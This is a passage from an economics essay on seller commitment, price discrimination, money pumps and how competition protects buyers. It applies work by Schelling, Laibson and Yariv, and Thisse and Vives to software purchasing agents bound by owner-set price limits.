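With three low-valuation buyers, the Pacman outcome is the only equilibrium. The seller can credibly hold out for $100 because the extra $80 from one high-valuation buyer exceeds the $60 of low-price sales that holding out delays. With five low-valuation buyers, the delayed sales are worth $100, more than the extra $80, so the threat is weaker. The Pacman outcome, in which the seller earns $300, is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which all seven buyers pay about $20 at once and the seller earns about $140. Montez shows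 that any profit between these two is also possible. In some equilibria, the seller holds the price slightly above $20 while each high-valuation buyer waits for the other to buy first, until one gives in.

The smallest unit of money also affects how much the seller can gain. *Coase versus Pacman* (von der Fehr and Kuhn, 1995) shows that a patient seller facing a finite number of buyers discriminates perfectly if prices can take any value. If the buyers are a continuum and prices must be in whole units, such as cents, sufficiently patient buyers get the low price. When both the buyers and the possible prices are finite, as in real markets, many outcomes are possible. Knowing every valuation therefore doesn't guarantee the seller the whole gain, because the result also depends on what buyers expect the seller to do next.

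### When the seller commits first

Sellers can use the same tactics. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The house buyer wins if he is first to say "$16,000, cross my heart", but if the seller is first to say "$19,000", the buyer does best to pay it. If they bargain by letter, each may commit before hearing from the other, and then there is no sale. Two firms using software agents could easily do the same. If one instructs its purchasing agent to pay at most $50 for the licence and the other instructs its sales agent to accept no less than $90, they lose the whole $60 surplus.

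In Schelling's account, someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter them from making their own. An owner gets a similar advantage by sending out an agent with a fixed limit and no way to ask for new instructions, if the seller knows about both restrictions.

A seller with many customers may have more reason to hold firm than the buyer does. Suppose ten agents each value the licence at $100, and one of them refuses to pay more than $50. Selling to it would earn the seller $10. But if the other nine then did the same, the seller would lose $50 on each of them, or $450 in total, so it may prefer to lose the one customer. Schelling describes the usual excuse, "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else", and points out that the excuse works only if others can find out about the concession. A large buyer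 can make the same argument to each of its suppliers.

An agent can't always tell whether a seller is committed to its price. In the model in *Uncertain Commitment Power in a Durable Good Monopoly* (Seres, 2024), a seller who can't commit still starts with a high price and cuts it later to reach the remaining buyers. A high opening price is therefore weak evidence that the price will last. If the seller also uses a program, and the buyer can query copies of it, the buyer could check whether it would later cut the price.

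Some selling methods also depend on the seller having more bargaining power than the buyer. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies auctions with a secret reserve, the lowest price the seller has set for a sale. If bidding stops below the reserve, the platform sends the seller and the highest bidder to negotiate. The seller then expects to earn as much as from a binding public reserve, assuming the seller has all the bargaining power and can insist on the reserve. That assumption would fail if the bidder had a fixed limit below the reserve.

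Buyers also can't always rely on a seller's inability to commit to future prices. A buyer who refuses an offer usually lowers the seller's estimate of its valuation, which leads to better offers later. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) shows that this protection weakens when one seller offers many goods. If the buyer's values for the goods are independent, the seller can predict their average fairly well, so a refusal of the whole bundle gives the seller little reason to think the bundle is worth much less to the buyer. The seller's revenue per good then can't be far below a cautious estimate of that average, even without commitment.

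Buyers also lose by waiting, and the loss is often greatest for those with the most to gain. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026) models an online market in Japan where individuals sell to one another. The buyers with the highest valuations lose most from a slow negotiation, so they pay the listed price, while those with the lowest valuations look for a cheaper seller. A firm that can't work without a licence is like the high-valuation buyers, and a refusal policy that delayed the purchase by a month might cost it more than the $50 it hoped to save.

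### Whether refusing requires coherence

An agent with cyclic preferences can also follow a refusal policy. If it prefers licence A to B, B to C and C to A, it may have no single valuation for any of them, but its owner can still forbid it to pay more than $50 for a licence. A seller then gets no more from the first sale than it would from a coherent agent with the same limit.

A price limit on the first purchase doesn't stop a money pump, which works through later swaps. The owner could add a rule that the agent must never return to an earlier holding with less money than it had then. In the earlier pump, the agent would still pay $4 to swap A for C and $4 to swap C for B, but it would refuse to pay $4 to get A back. It would then be stuck with B and have $8 less than it started with, although it prefers A to B.

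The rule that protects an agent with incomplete preferences also works better here. If the agent refuses any licence it ranks below one it has already given up, it will accept C but turn down B. It ends up with C after paying $4, and it prefers C to A even at that price.

Both rules need memory. If an agent starts every session afresh, a trader can still lead it around the cycle one session at a time. The owner could prevent this by keeping the record outside the agent, for example in the payment software that approves each purchase.

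An agent that keeps no record of the past can respond to an offer based only on what it holds now, so it is safe only if none of its cycle sums is positive. This condition holds for any coherent agent with fixed dollar values, but not for one that will pay for every step of a cycle.

Premise 4 therefore holds for prices but only partly for money pumps. Coherence doesn't help an agent keep its gain when a seller knows its valuation, since the useful protection is a limit that any agent could adopt. Coherence does protect an agent from a money pump, even if the agent remembers nothing, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences needs a record of its trades and a rule for using it.

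### How rival sellers bid away the gain

An agent may not need a refusal policy if several sellers want its business. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of somebody who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because competing shops sell apples to everyone at the ordinary price. If they believed that only one farm's apples would work, and the farmer knew it, the farmer could charge them far more.

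Suppose two sellers know that the purchasing agent values the licence at $100. One can supply it for $40 and the other for $45. If the first asks for $100, the second can offer $99, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price is about $45. The agent gains $55 and the cheaper seller makes $5. Each rival offer improves the agent's outside option, so knowing its valuation no longer helps either seller raise the price.

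Sellers keep some pricing power if their products differ. *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (Thisse and Vives, 1988) studies two firms that can charge customers in different places different prices. The same reasoning applies to two competing versions of a licence. Suppose each version costs $40 to supply, and buyers' needs are spread evenly along a range, with one version fitting perfectly at one end and the other at the opposite end. A buyer at either end values the ill-fitting version $20 less, and a buyer in the middle values both equally.

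If each seller has to charge everyone the same price, both charge $60. But if the sellers can see each firm's needs and set individual prices, they compete for every firm separately. A firm that strongly prefers one version still pays $60, but a firm halfway between the two versions pays $40. The average price falls to $50, and the sellers' profits halve.

Both sellers would earn more if neither used this knowledge, but Thisse and Vives find that discrimination is the only equilibrium in their duopoly, even when the firms can first commit to uniform prices. This result depends on which firm sets its price first. A later paper, *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, reverses that order and finds that both firms may price uniformly if customers' valuations are low. Norman and Thisse argue in *Product Variety and Welfare under Discriminatory and Mill Pricing Policies* that discrimination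 makes existing firms compete harder but, in the longer term, strongly discourages new firms from entering.

### How competition stops a pump

Competition can also protect inconsistent buyers. Laibson illustrates this with a consumer who has 3 units of a good to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Her satisfaction on each day is the logarithm of what she consumes, and she always gives later days half the weight of the present one. So today she cares equally about the second and third days, but tomorrow, though she doesn't expect it, she will care twice as much about the second as about the third.

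A trader with no rivals can exploit her with two offers, both of which she accepts. He first offers to divide her consumption more evenly between the last two days, in return for slightly less in total. On the second day, he offers to move consumption back towards that day, again for slightly less in total.

| Stage | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
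| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With one trader, she ends up with less on every day and loses about a third of a unit in total. Competing traders exchange the days one for one, so she ends where she started even though she changes her mind just as often. A consumer who foresaw her change of mind would keep 3, 2 and 1 even with the single trader.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In their competitive economy, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The basic reason is the same one Cournot gave for exchange rates: if everybody trades at a single list of prices, a cycle of trades costs the consumer nothing, however circular her preferences.

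### What the theorem assumes

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out the theorem's conditions. Consumers must know current and future prices, which stay fixed. Their preferences must be time-separable, meaning that total utility is the sum of the utilities from each period. Within each period, more consumption must always be better, with diminishing returns. The theorem is about people whose tastes change over time, so it doesn't directly cover an agent whose preferences among three licences are circular at a single moment.

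The argument from a single price list still helps such an agent, unless trading is costly. Take the earlier agent that will pay $40 to upgrade from licence A to C and will accept $30 to go back. Suppose rival dealers let anyone swap in either direction for a $35 price difference. The agent pays $35 to upgrade, receives $35 for swapping back and loses nothing. If each transfer also costs it $4, it will still accept both swaps, paying $39 and receiving $31, and lose $8 a round. No dealer profits, but the agent eventually runs out of money. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) describes an earlier version of the theorem, in which transaction costs likewise make Dutch books plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. A purchasing agent that keeps no memory between sessions could easily have such beliefs.

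AI trading could break the other conditions too. An agent gets no protection from competing sellers if it asks only one for a quotation, or if its owner has tied it to one marketplace. Rival sellers whose pricing programs coordinate would act like a single seller. If a seller can change its later prices after seeing what an agent buys first, the agent no longer knows those prices in advance.

Time-separability is a doubtful assumption for software, since an add-on may be worthless without the program it extends. Selden and Wei describe a counterexample by Laibson and Yariv in which a consumer without time-separable preferences loses wealth even in a competitive market. On the first day she cares only about consumption on the third, but on the second day her utility is

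ln(*c*₁ + *αc*₂ + *c*₃) + *c*₂,

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts consumed on each day and *α* is between 0 and 1. If *α* is one half, all prices are 1 and she enters the second day with one unit of wealth, she will spend it all that day and leave nothing for the third. If she enters with half a unit, she will save all of it. On the first day, therefore, she does best to throw half her wealth away.

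### What competition leaves untouched

Trading at fair prices can still harm an inconsistent buyer. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, she ends up with 3, 2 and 1 after competitive trading. She still has 6 units in total, so nobody has pumped her, but she would have been better off not trading according to her preferences on each of the three days.

Random errors in judging products also let sellers keep a profit. Laibson describes a market in which each buyer's estimate of each product's value contains an error drawn from a bell curve. With 1,000 sellers, the mark-up over cost is still about 48 per cent of what it is with 10, and with a million sellers it is still 32 per cent. The mark-up is proportional to the size of the errors. This could matter for language models, whose valuations can vary from one attempt to the next. If agents across the market averaged 25 independent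 estimates before choosing, the errors and the mark-up would both fall to a fifth of their size.

Hidden charges can also persist when sellers compete. Laibson found a printer on sale for $29.99 that would use about $2,400 of ink over four years at the recommended rate of printing. In one survey, only 3 per cent of printer buyers said they knew the ink cost per page when they bought. An agent that compares only listed prices would also overlook such charges.

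A rival may gain nothing by exposing hidden fees. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half of the customers pay $40 in fees that they didn't expect. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, so careless customers pay $120 and careful ones pay $80. An honest bank could advertise an account at $100 with no fees and explain how its competitors' fees work, but customers who understood this would do better to keep their current accounts and avoid the fees, as long as avoiding them took less than $20 worth of effort.
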